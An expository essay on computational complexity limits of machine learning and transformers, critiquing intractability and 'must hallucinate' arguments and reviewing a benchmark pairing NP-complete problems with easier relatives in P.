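In the formal version, called AI-by-Learning, each situation is a string of n bits and each behaviour a string of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might display in situation s. The engineer gets an integer K and a way of sampling from D, and must find a program A, at most K bits long, for which

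Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), with s drawn from D.

Blind guessing succeeds with probability |B_s|/|B|, which the paper assumes is the same in every situation. The engineer has to find such a program only with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ may be small, as long as each stays above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d when n is large.

This requirement is very weak. Suppose that n = 100, that people might display a quarter of all possible behaviours in any situation, and that ε = 1/n² and δ = 1/n. The engineer then succeeds if one attempt in a hundred produces a program that behaves acceptably 25.01% of the time.

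### The reduction

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that AI-by-Learning is hard by using it to solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. An instance consists of an integer k and a way of sampling from a distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y has one. One of two cases is guaranteed to hold:

- Perfect: some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x with probability 1.
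- Chance: no program of size at most k, however slow, predicts y with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is now a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to decide which case holds. If the constant is 1/2, the permitted advantage over guessing is about one in a thousand for n = 100 and about one in 10³⁰ for n = 10,000.

Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance, the problem of distinguishing perfect prediction from guesswork, is NP-hard. His proof uses randomised translations, so a fast method for the problem would put all of NP inside BPP, the randomised counterpart of P. Most theorists believe that NP is not contained in BPP, a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

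Suppose now that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. The following procedure would then decide Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, so that blind guessing is right half the time, and set K = k.
2. Run M on samples from D to get a program A.
3. Draw fresh samples from D and count how often A predicts y correctly.
4. Repeat the previous two steps many times and keep the most accurate program.
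5. Answer "perfect" if this program is noticeably better than guessing, and "chance" otherwise.

In the perfect case, a good program of the permitted size exists, so each run of M must have probability at least δ(n) of finding a program that beats guessing. If that probability is 1%, the chance that 1,000 runs all fail is about 0.004%. In the chance case, no program of size k or less beats guessing noticeably, so M cannot produce one. Testing each program on fresh samples separates the two cases. If the required advantage ε is one percentage point, a million samples measure a program's accuracy to within about a tenth of a point. Every step takes polynomial time, so M would contradict Hirahara's result if NP is not contained in BPP.

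The reduction is sound, but it relies on the size limit. It sets K equal to k, and the chance case excludes only programs up to that size. The proof does not cover an engineer who has far more memory than the shortest good program needs and could accept a longer one. The results of Kearns and Valiant do cover that situation, since they place no such limit on the learner's output, but they depend on cryptographic assumptions.

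### What the authors conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that nobody can build human-level AI by machine learning in the foreseeable future. They say any system that engineers produce within a few decades will be a "decoy" that errs in exponentially many situations and doesn't even approximate human behaviour. They extend this to general capacities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that engineers could not build the parts separately and then assemble them, because if both steps were tractable, building the whole would be too.

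They argue that the theorem applies to real engineering because Dr Ingenia works under ideal conditions. Real data are incomplete and come mostly from the internet, real engineers do not know every learning method, and real users expect more than a slight improvement on guessing. If the problem is intractable under ideal conditions, they reason, it must be at least as hard under real ones, which is why they call the result a lower bound.

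The Dutch trade magazine Computable reports van Rooij's conclusion more bluntly, saying that human-level AI is "impossible" and that there will never be enough computing power to create it through machine learning. In later articles, members of the group repeat that training AI to human-level cognition is intractable, and add that careful tests or even commonsense probes expose the decoys.

### Which distribution the proof covers

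In the main published objection, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that D has two meanings in the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the engineer's problem, D is the distribution of human situations and behaviour. But the reduction runs M on the distribution in a Perfect-vs-Chance instance, which can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail on such an instance, and then the reduction would not work.

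The proof is valid if M has to succeed on every sampleable distribution, but then "AI-by-Learning" is a misleading name for the general problem of learning efficient programs from examples. Guerzhoy notes that theorists have long known this problem to be hard. Hirahara's result adds a proof of hardness for programs of limited size, based on NP-hardness and without cryptographic assumptions.

Guerzhoy's reductio replaces "human behaviour" with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof would not change, because all it assumes about D is that a fast program can sample from it. It would therefore also show that nobody can learn to classify ImageNet, but neural networks have done this well since 2012.

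Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that ImageNet is a narrow task with a fixed set of categories, whereas human cognition handles an unlimited range of situations. They could add that intractability concerns how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, and a collection of photographs of limited size does not grow. But this reply doesn't apply to Guerzhoy's other example, learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A fast method can learn this task for images of every size, yet the same substitution would "prove" it intractable. Appealing to the range of human cognition doesn't help the argument either, because the reduction never uses that range. Its situations are plain bit strings and its behaviours are single bits.

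How hard it is to meet the success condition depends heavily on D. Suppose situations have 1,000 bits and behaviours 100 bits, and people might display a trillion different behaviours in each situation. Blind guessing then succeeds about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so with ε = 1/n², a program has to behave acceptably in just over one situation in a million. A program that always prints "I don't know" would pass, since people might say that in far more than one situation in a million. So the task as formally defined is probably trivial on the distribution of human behaviour. It is hard on Hirahara's distributions because their two possible labels can be arranged so that no short program does better than a coin toss.

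A program that always prints "I don't know" isn't human-like, and a stricter success condition would exclude it. But the lower-bound argument depends on even the low standard being infeasible to meet on real human data. Guerzhoy identifies the underlying mistake in how van Rooij and colleagues changed the engineer's problem. They made it easier in several ways but harder by requiring success on every sampleable distribution, so its difficulty gives no lower bound on the difficulty of the original. Their inference that existing systems fail even the low standard has the same weakness. The studies they cite, in which apparent human-likeness disappeared under stricter testing, are better evidence, though only about the systems tested.

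Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply, but Guerzhoy reports that both their paper and van Rooij's public comments treat the restriction to sampleable distributions as significant. The restriction excludes data that no fast process could produce. It still allows pairs of inputs and outputs from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input beyond practical recovery, because a fast program can sample them. Nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles such data.

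### Barriers to a repaired proof

Guerzhoy does not rule out a better proof, but he describes obstacles to one. A proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of "human-like", or at least of the distribution D, so that a known hard problem can be translated into it. Human behaviour is also highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and sentences mostly follow a grammar, so many sampleable distributions could not describe people.

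One might instead look for human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can carry out algorithms by hand, so the data could include someone encrypting messages with a secret key. Guerzhoy objects that the difficulty depends heavily on what the data leave out. Including the intermediate steps may make learning easy, as it does for parity. Learning may be impossible if the data exclude both the steps and the key, but only because someone selected the data to make it so. His extreme example is the one-time pad, a cipher that uses fresh random bits for every message. No learner can predict its output without the pad, but this implies nothing interesting about human intelligence.

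Van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion would not follow even if a natural subset of behaviour were unlearnable. People cannot predict the output of someone else's secret cipher, for example, so failing to predict it does not make a machine less human-like. To support the conclusion, a theorem would have to identify behaviour that people learn from one another but machines cannot learn from the same evidence.

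The remaining obstacle is inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. Without such a preference, learning is impossible. Suppose a learner has seen binary labels for five of the eight three-bit strings. The other three strings can be labeled in eight ways, and if all eight are equally likely, every method of prediction gets 1.5 of the three labels right on average. Theorists call results of this kind "no free lunch" theorems. In a standard version, if a learner sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is always some distribution on which a perfect rule exists but the learner, with probability at least 1/7, errs on at least an eighth of new inputs.

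In a no-free-lunch theorem, the learner lacks information, because it can't infer anything about the other labels from those it has seen. If a program of limited size fits human behaviour, a moderate number of examples gives Dr Ingenia enough information to identify a good one, by Valiant's formula, but the search for it is hard. A suitable bias can help with both problems. Gaussian elimination, for example, considers only parity functions, so it needs fewer examples and searches quickly.

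Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, the design behind the early success on ImageNet. Connecting every point of a 1,000-by-1,000 image to every unit of an equally large layer takes a trillion weights. A convolutional layer instead applies one small detector, often with only nine weights, at every position. This bias assumes that an edge or a patch of fur looks much the same wherever it appears. Rearranging the points of every photograph in the same way would preserve the information but remove most of the detectors' advantage. The bias works because of how photographs are structured, so a proof that no bias works for human behaviour would need facts about people.

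According to Neerlandistiek (2024), a website about Dutch language and literature, van Rooij presented the theorem in a talk as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That wording is more cautious than the paper's conclusion. Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose an architecture, and whether any of them suits human cognition is an empirical question.

Guerzhoy does not show that learning from human data is tractable, and he says so explicitly. He allows that people may never find a good inductive bias for human-level AI, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved such AI inevitable. If some part of human cognition behaves like a cipher with a hidden key, training on records of behaviour could fail however large the data set.

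The theorem cannot settle whether training can find a good model. Guerzhoy compares this to satisfiability, which is NP-complete in general even though 2-SAT formulas are easy to solve. Nobody has shown whether the particular distribution of human behaviour is easy or hard to learn.

### The argument from evolution

Evolution used limited resources to produce human minds, which seems to show that the task cannot be intractable. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) turns this into a dilemma for people who think that physical processes produced human language and that producing it is computationally intractable if P ≠ NP. They must believe either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP, since that doubt is merely uncommon among theorists.

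Evolution produced minds in one environment, and that environment could be an easy instance of a problem that is hard in general. If so, evolution could have succeeded without P = NP or an extraordinary accident.

Evolution produced the human genome without trying every possibility. By rough estimates, about 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived on Earth. If each had tested a different genome, they could have covered all strings of about 133 bits, but the human genome contains about six billion bits. Natural selection reached it through a long series of changes, most of which left the organism able to survive and reproduce. Unless this was extreme luck, the problem had structure that a simple process could exploit.

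The reply that Earth was lucky relies on a selection effect. In a large enough universe, even an event with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ may happen somewhere, and only creatures in such a place can ask how they came to exist. Human existence therefore doesn't show that minds were likely to evolve.

Animals provide some evidence against this reply. Octopuses and crows solve problems, and their last common ancestors with humans probably had much simpler brains. If complex problem-solving evolved more than once on Earth, the steps leading to it can hardly have been astronomically unlikely, because one intelligent species would have been enough to produce observers. But human language evolved only once, as far as anyone knows, so the last step could still have been a rare accident.

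The selection effect explains even less of children's success at learning. Every generation, billions of children learn human behaviour from a limited number of examples, starting from genomes that each hold less than a gigabyte of information. This is much closer to Dr Ingenia's task than evolution is, and it succeeds too regularly to be luck. Human behaviour can therefore be learned with the resources of one brain and one childhood, given the right starting point.

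However, evolution may have done the hard part by finding that starting point, in which case the selection effect could still apply to the genome. Children also act in the world and get responses from other people, while a model trained on records learns only from what people wrote down. Evolution selected organisms by whether they survived and reproduced, not by how well they imitated a data set, and it had billions of years and a whole planet to do it. Its success shows that some physical process can produce minds, but a training run that does the same could still require far more computation than anyone can afford.

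## How much a model can compute before it answers

After training, a model's weights no longer change. Between reading a question and finishing its answer, the model must compute anything the weights do not already contain. In July 2025 Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, and his son Varin argued in *Hallucination Stations* that this computation is too limited for many ordinary tasks. They wrote that a language model given a task beyond a certain complexity "will unavoidably hallucinate", which normally means giving a false or unfounded answer. Landymore reported the claim for the website Futurism in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, and noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed.

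### The work behind one token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of d numbers, where the width d is often several thousand, and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a step called attention scores every pair of positions by comparing their lists, then uses the scores as weights to average information from across the text. One comparison takes about d multiplications, so comparing all pairs among N tokens takes about N²·d. A small network then processes each position separately, which takes a number of multiplications proportional to N·d². After the last layer, the list at the final position determines the probability of each possible next token.

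To write another token, the model repeats the process on a text one token longer. In practice it stores the earlier results, so the attention for each new token takes only about N·d operations per layer.

The amount of computation a model does depends on the length of the text, not its difficulty. Sikka and Sikka counted 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations when the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct processed a prompt of 17 tokens. The count was the same for a request to explain renewable energy and for a quadratic equation.

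Very little of that work is attention. The model has about 3.2 billion weights and uses each for one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 109 billion operations for 17 tokens. For the same 17 tokens and a width d of 3,072, N²·d is less than a million. The formula describes how computation grows for texts much longer than d, but greatly understates the computation for short ones.

### What a single pass cannot do

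Theorists compare one pass through a transformer to a circuit, a network of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many steps must happen one after another. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

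Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its numbers have at most c·log n bits for an input of n tokens, where c is a constant. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, so the assumption is close to the 16 or 32 bits that real models use. The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit. Attention averages n numbers, which a circuit with majority gates can do at constant depth. Because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit also has constant depth. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the limit to more precise arithmetic, in which numbers have polynomially many bits.

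Suppose a ball is under one of five cups in a row, and somebody swaps two cups at a time. A program can track the ball by updating its position after every swap. A transformer that must answer in one pass cannot track it through swap sequences of every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and allows circuit depth to grow in proportion to log n.

But this limit may apply only to sequences far longer than any that people would write. A network can combine swaps 1 and 2, swaps 3 and 4, and so on, all at once, and then combine the results in pairs until one is left. For 1,024 swaps this takes ten rounds, which could fit in a model with a hundred layers. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their result concerns large enough inputs and leaves open what a transformer can do on small ones.

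In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) prove a numerical limit for a single layer only. A prompt lists the mother of each of n people, then the profession of each of n possible mothers, and asks for the profession of John's mother. The layer collects information about mothers and professions at the same time, so it has to summarise the professions before the mother's name is available. With H attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step), width d per head and p bits per number, the summary has H(d + 1)p bits. A full list of professions takes n·log₂ n bits if there are n different ones.

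With 96 heads, a width of 128 and 16-bit numbers, the summary has 198,144 bits, which is too few once n exceeds about 14,400. For 100,000 people with random professions, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 29%. A second layer removes this obstacle, because the first layer can find the mother and the second can look up her profession.

Peng and colleagues use a simpler argument about memory for transformers with any fixed number of layers. A program can calculate such a transformer's output while storing little more than a few counters that mark positions in the text, because it can recalculate intermediate numbers whenever it needs them. Its memory use grows only as log N. Most theorists believe that no program with so little memory can solve every instance of 2-SAT, the version of satisfiability with two variables per clause. If they are right, no such transformer can solve every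 instance in a single pass either.

Yet an ordinary program solves 2-SAT easily. The limits on a single pass exclude problems that take many steps in sequence, including many that a laptop solves quickly, so they have little to do with NP-hardness. Most of these limits also depend on unproved assumptions. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, or even than NP, so the claim that one pass cannot decide every 3-SAT formula is unproved too, although it would follow from P ≠ NP.

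### Writing out the steps

These theorems don't apply to a model that writes a chain of thought, because it reads its own intermediate text before it answers. In the cups example, it can write down the ball's position after each swap, and each new position depends only on the previous one and the current swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports experiments on rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions. Accuracy rose sharply when the chain listed the partial results.

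The general result comes from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), which shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. This machine has tapes of symbols, heads that each read and write one symbol at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each token in the chain of thought records one step: the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the direction each head moved.

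The difficulty is that no token records the whole tape. To find the symbol under a head, the transformer does the following:

1. It adds up all of the head's earlier moves to get its present position.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position.
3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote there at that step.

Attention can do all of this in a fixed number of layers, and the machine's rules then determine the next token. A machine that runs for t steps therefore needs a chain of about t tokens.

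In the other direction, an ordinary program can imitate the transformer. With n input tokens and t written tokens, it has to make at most about (n + t)² comparisons between positions. If TIME(t) stands for the problems that a Turing machine solves in a number of steps proportional to t, and CoT(t) for those that a transformer solves with t intermediate tokens, then

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(n² + t²),

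where the right-hand side leaves out factors that grow only as powers of log n. If t is a polynomial in n, both ends of this chain are polynomial time, so such transformers solve exactly the problems in P.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) collects these and related results. The number of layers is constant in every row of the table.

| Intermediate tokens | Bits per number | What the transformer can solve |
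|---|---|---|
| None | Constant | Only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates |
| None | Proportional to log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Proportional to log n | All problems solvable in linear time, none that need much more than n² steps |
| Polynomial in n | Proportional to log n | Exactly the problems in P |
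| Unlimited | Proportional to log n | Everything that a Turing machine can solve |

The results for linear and polynomial chains assume a slightly idealised transformer. Its attention gives equal weight to the positions with the highest score and none to the rest, each position attends only to earlier ones, and the step that rescales the numbers in each layer is more flexible than usual. The result in the last row also holds for softmax attention, the kind in common use, so the idealised attention is probably not essential.

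A more serious reservation is that the theorems show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal say explicitly that they do not show that training finds these weights. They add that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is likely to be impractical. For example, a method that takes n² steps requires a chain of a million tokens for an input of 1,000 tokens.

The chain can be longer than the text a model can read at once. Fortnow points out that a machine's next step depends only on its present configuration, so a model can discard earlier configurations. Some systems already do something similar when they summarise a long conversation to continue it.

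### The argument that models must hallucinate

Sikka and Sikka estimate that a model performs about N²·d steps for a prompt of N tokens, and they argue that it cannot correctly complete a task that needs more. Their theorem covers any prompt that contains a task of complexity "O(n³) or higher", where n is smaller than N. It applies to both language models and agents built on them.

The comparison treats the computation for one token as the computation for the whole answer. Suppose a model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 100,000. Its attention then involves about 101,000² pairs of positions instead of 1,000², roughly 10,000 times as many. Sikka and Sikka describe how models produce output one token at a time, but they do not add up the computation for all the tokens.

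Sikka and Sikka's first example is a request to list every string of k tokens from a set of n. With two tokens and k = 10, there are 1,024 strings, and a model can write them all because it runs a new pass for every token it prints. With k = 30, there are over a billion strings, more than any model can print in one answer. Any program would need just as long an output. Sikka and Sikka extend the claim to counting the strings, but that doesn't require listing them. The answer is nᵏ, or 1,073,741,824 for two tokens and k = 30.

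#### What the time-hierarchy theorem proves

The proof of their theorem relies on a 1965 result by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. If one time limit grows sufficiently faster than another, some yes-or-no problems can be solved within the larger limit but not within the smaller one. The standard proof constructs such a problem. The input is the text of a program, and the task is to run that program on its own text for a limited time and then give the opposite answer. Any program that finishes within that limit gives the wrong answer when the input is its own text.

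This establishes that harder problems exist, but it doesn't show that matrix multiplication or route planning is one of them. That would require a proof that every possible method for the task is slow, and such proofs are rare. Nobody has proved that 3-SAT needs even n² steps on a general-purpose computer. The usual label "O(n³)" only means that some method takes at most about n³ steps. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices in about n²·⁸¹ steps, and later methods have lower exponents.

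The hierarchy theorem is also a worst-case statement. It implies that a program that is too fast must err on some inputs, whereas Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model will hallucinate on every prompt that contains a sufficiently complex task. The theorem does not prevent a model from multiplying two 3-by-3 matrices, which takes 27 multiplications by the schoolbook method.

Sikka and Sikka partly avoid this objection by counting a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reaches it "accidentally", without carrying out the task properly. But then the theorem is no longer about whether users can rely on the answers.

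#### Matrices

Even if multiplying two n-by-n matrices did take n³ steps, it would fit the stated budget. The two matrices have 2n² entries, so a prompt that contains them has at least N = 2n² tokens. In terms of N, the n³ multiplications amount to

n³ = (N/2)^1.5, or about 0.35 × N^1.5,

which grows more slowly than N². For n = 100, the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens and the product takes a million multiplications, while N² alone is 400 million.

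Sikka and Sikka say that a model will fail when the matrices' dimensions exceed the size of its vocabulary, the set of tokens it can use. But the number of multiplications does not depend on the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, matrices that large would also have over 16 billion entries each, far too many to fit in any current prompt.

Another of their examples is the Floyd–Warshall method, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of places in a network in about n³ steps. A full table of direct distances takes about n² tokens, so the same calculation applies. If each place has only a few roads, the prompt can be much shorter, and n³ may exceed N². But for such networks, other methods take only about n²·log n steps.

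A model with enough operations to multiply large matrices may still get the answer wrong, because its weights may not use those operations well. Fortnow describes neural networks as notoriously bad at multiplying large numbers, although they can write code that does it.

#### Checking a route

Sikka and Sikka also argue that one agent cannot check another's work, because checking is often harder than doing the task. Their example is a claim that a certain route through 20 cities is the shortest. They require the checker to work "without leveraging precomputed bounds, heuristics, or other approximations", so it must compare the route with all of the roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ others.

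That condition rules out the lower bounds on tour length that people use in practice to prove a route optimal. Even without them, a checker doesn't have to try every route. A method from the 1960s finds, for each set of cities and each city in the set, the shortest path from the start that visits the whole set and ends at that city. It uses the results for smaller sets to compute those for larger ones, and finds the best tour of 20 cities in fewer than 200 million steps. That is less than N²·d for a prompt of 400 tokens and a width of 3,072. But the number of steps roughly doubles with each added city, so the method soon becomes too slow.

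Checking an answer can also take much less computation than finding it. To test whether C is the product of two n×n matrices A and B, one can pick a random list r of zeros and ones, calculate B·r and then A·(B·r), and compare the result with C·r. This takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³. If C is wrong, each test reveals it with probability at least 1/2, so 20 tests leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing the error. Sikka and Sikka claim that verifying a task of this complexity would in general take at least n³ steps, and this test is a counterexample.

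Part of the argument about checking holds. If NP ≠ coNP, some shortest tours have no short proof that they are the shortest, so no agent could confirm them quickly, whatever the first agent supplied. This difficulty comes from the problem, so it would be the same for a person or a conventional program.

#### Reasoning models

Sikka and Sikka do not believe that writing thousands of tokens before answering helps reasoning models, because the basic operation is unchanged and the token budget is far smaller than many complex tasks require. They present this as an intuition and promise a more rigorous analysis in later work.

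The first reason fails because every computer works by repeating simple operations, and Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows that a fixed transformer can carry out any polynomial-time computation by repeating its own operation. Sikka and Sikka add that a single step of the reasoning might be too complex, but a long computation can always be divided into steps as small as those of a Turing machine. They also grant that several language models working together can do more than one model alone. A single model called many times in a row, as in an agent, gains extra computation in the same way, yet they apply their theorem to agents.

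The second reason is sound when the output or the search is exponentially long. Sikka and Sikka cite a study by researchers at Apple that used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, but 20 take 1,048,575, which would fill a million-token window even at one token per move. Willison noted in a June 2025 blog post about the study that reasoning models run out of output tokens when such puzzles are made large enough.

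The solution to the Tower of Hanoi is long but easy to produce, since a program of a few lines can print it. An exhaustive search is a better example of a task that a token budget rules out. A model that tried one assignment per token would need about a million tokens to try every assignment of a 20-variable Boolean formula, and about a billion for 30 variables. Better search methods would let it handle much larger formulas in many cases, as they do for ordinary solvers, but no known method does so for all formulas.

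### What a polynomial budget excludes

A correct limit remains even without the argument about computation per token. If a transformer with fixed weights answered every 3-SAT formula correctly after a chain of thought of polynomial length, an ordinary program could imitate it in polynomial time, and P would equal NP, which most theorists consider false. If the transformer sampled its tokens and was right with high probability, NP would be contained in BPP, which most theorists also consider false. Weights that grow with the input length act as advice, and theorists do not expect polynomial advice to be enough for NP-hard problems either.

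This reasoning uses only one fact about transformers, that they run in polynomial time, so it applies equally to conventional software and to a person with pencil and paper. It holds however clever the system is, because it covers every method the system could follow within its time limit.

The limit concerns all input sizes. A real model reads a bounded amount of text, so the limit's relevance to it depends on how quickly the work grows over the sizes it receives. Peng and colleagues call results of this kind "mere warnings". They point out that difficulties can start at quite small sizes but don't have to, since people solve very large 3-SAT instances in practice.

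A system that cannot solve a problem need not give a false answer. A routing program that runs out of time can correctly report the best tour it has found and a lower limit on the length of any tour. A language model can likewise report that it found a route of 512 kilometres but has not shown that the route is the shortest.

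## What tests of language models on hard problems show

Theorems about transformers describe what some set of weights could compute, so only experiments can show which problems trained models get wrong. Four properties of a task might predict failure, and each would predict different results.

| If failure depends on | Tests should find that |
|---|---|
| The problem's class | Models do much worse on NP-complete problems than on similar problems in P |
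| The instance | Within one problem, models do worst on the instances that also slow down ordinary solvers |
| The length of the work | Models fail when an answer takes many steps or symbols, even if every step is easy |
| Unfamiliarity | Models fail when the wording or the answer is rare, even if the computation is the same |

Several of these can be true at once, and they are hard to separate. *NPHardEval* (Fan, Hua and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark built around complexity classes, has 900 questions on problems in P, NP-complete problems and other NP-hard problems. But each task has a single fixed wording, and the tasks in one class have little in common with those in another. A lower score on the harder classes could therefore come from the class or from other differences between the tasks.

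### Problems in pairs

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that removes some of those differences by pairing each of twelve NP-complete problems with a relative in P that differs in one feature. For example, colouring the points of a network so that connected points differ is NP-complete with three colours. It is easy with two, because choosing a colour for one point determines the colours of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, and so on.

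The benchmark, P2NPCBench, contains 2,114 statements of these problems, most of them disguised as stories. A model reads a statement and writes one Python program, which the graders run on a set of test instances. The program passes only if it gets every test right within the time limit.

Twelve models passed 35.4% of the NP-complete statements on average and 63.8% of those in P. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 68.4% and 94.4%. Every model did worse on the NP-complete side overall, and so did 137 of the 144 combinations of a model and a problem pair. The averages for seven of the pairs show how much the gap varies:

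| NP-complete version | Passed | Version in P | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs that each visit machines in their own order | 28.6% | Schedule jobs that all visit the same two machines in the same order | 73.6% |
| Schedule tasks with prerequisites on several machines | 36.8% | The same on one machine | 78.6% |
| Colour a network's points with three colours | 40.0% | With two colours | 74.7% |
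| 3-SAT | 45.5% | 2-SAT | 70.8% |
| Put a network's points in a row with the shortest total connections | 20.1% | The same for a network without loops | 45.5% |
| Match items in threes | 64.4% | Match items in twos | 69.6% |
| Colour connections, three at each point, with three colours | 24.2% | Colour connections between two separate groups of points | 26.7% |

Complexity class predicts which version in each pair models do worse on, but it is a much weaker predictor when comparing problems from different pairs. For example, models did far better at matching items in threes, which is NP-complete, than at colouring the connections between two groups, which is in P. A colouring always exists in the second problem, but the method for constructing one is not obvious.

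The two problems in a pair also differ in how much code they require. With one machine, any order that respects the prerequisites is optimal, and a program of a few lines can find one. With several machines, the program has to search through possible schedules. Comparing the two problems therefore also means comparing long programs with short ones.

### How the programs failed

If computational hardness were the main obstacle, most failures should come from correct programs that run for too long. Sayeedi and colleagues scored the programs for NP-complete statements at time limits of 1, 2, 5 and 10 seconds, which the models knew in advance. Raising the limit tenfold increased the average pass rate only from 28.5% to 31.9%, and no model gained more than 5.1 percentage points. (The main results give each problem family equal weight, which may be why their average of 35.4% is higher.)

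The paper concludes that most of the programs were wrong or broken rather than slow. The time limits alone are weak evidence for this. If a search's running time doubles with each added variable, ten times as much time allows only about three more variables, so a correct exhaustive search would also have gained little from the extra time.

The types of failure are more informative. The paper gives the share of test cases that failed and how the failures divide into types. Multiplying the two gives each type as a share of all test cases:

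| Result | NP-complete | P |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashed | 27% | 9% |
| It gave a wrong answer | 20% | 18% |
| It ran out of time | 14% | 11% |
| All failures | 61% | 38% |

Crashes account for about 18 points of the 23-percentage-point gap between the classes. Nearly half of the crashes on NP-complete problems were syntax or indentation errors, caused by code that was incomplete or had prose mixed in. Another 27.1% came from programs that misread the input format. These faults are not directly related to NP-hardness.

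The figures for crashes on NP-complete problems are estimates, because the grader had recorded crashes on those problems as wrong answers. The researchers re-ran a random sample of 300 of these failures to separate crashes from actual wrong answers. A program with a syntax error fails all its tests, so counting test cases gives broken programs more weight than counting statements would.

It is unclear why broken code was so much more common in replies to the NP-complete statements. Models may have written longer replies to those statements and reached the limit of 32,768 tokens more often. That would support the length of the work as an explanation, but the published categories don't separate replies that were cut off from those with prose in the code.

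Other crashes did come from exponential growth. One problem was to decide whether 120 chosen sites in a network of 180 could be connected within a cost limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote a well-known exact method that stores an entry for every subset of the chosen sites, and Python could not create a list of 2¹²⁰ entries. (The program also misread the cost limit as the number of a site.) For a problem about arranging 50 workstations, the same model wrote a correct method that ran out of memory because it needed a table with 2⁵⁰ entries. Both times the model used an exact method on an instance far too large for it, which fits the class explanation better than a missing bracket does.

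In general, the test instances do not seem to have been too hard to solve. Every problem has a reference program, which the researchers checked by hand. However, they made some of the large tests by planting a solution, as Gal and colleagues did with their satisfiable formulas. They describe some planted colourings, on networks of up to about 1,200 points, as infeasible to find by search. If every colouring statement had such a test, hardly any program could pass. Yet Gemma-3-4B, the weakest model, passed all the tests on 28.3% of the three-colour statements, so either many statements lack such tests or the tests are easier than the researchers suggest.

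The average pass rate of 35.4% is a poor basis for estimating how many of these tasks are too hard for a program, because GPT-5.6 Sol passed almost twice as many as the average under the same conditions.

### The same problem in other words

P2NPCBench also provides evidence about unfamiliarity, because models attempted both the original and reworded statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each statement for up to ten rounds, trying to make a panel of four other models fail. Each rewrite had to keep the same correct answer for every input. Automatic checks ran the reference program on the new examples, and a model outside the panel had to solve the new version. Some rewrites made a hard problem seem to have a shortcut, while others made an easy problem seem to need advanced methods.

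Average accuracy on the NP-complete problems fell from 61.4% with the original statements to 41.9% with the last rewrites. On the problems in P, it fell from 86.0% to 56.4%, so the gap between the classes shrank from 24.6 to 14.5 points. These averages appear to weight the statements differently from the main results, so they are best compared only with each other.

The contrast was largest for satisfiability. Accuracy on 2-SAT started at 94.0% and fell by 48.6 points, while accuracy on 3-SAT fell by 8.7 points. By the last rewrite, models did worse on 2-SAT than on 3-SAT. The rewrites did not make 2-SAT any harder for a program that used the right method, so the difficulty was in recognising which method applied.

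Sayeedi and colleagues infer that part of the original gap came from familiarity with textbook wording. This is plausible, but the problems in P also went through more rounds of rewriting, an average of 6.62 against 4.96. Rewriting continued until the panel failed, which took longer on the easier problems. The extra rounds may explain some of the larger loss on the problems in P.

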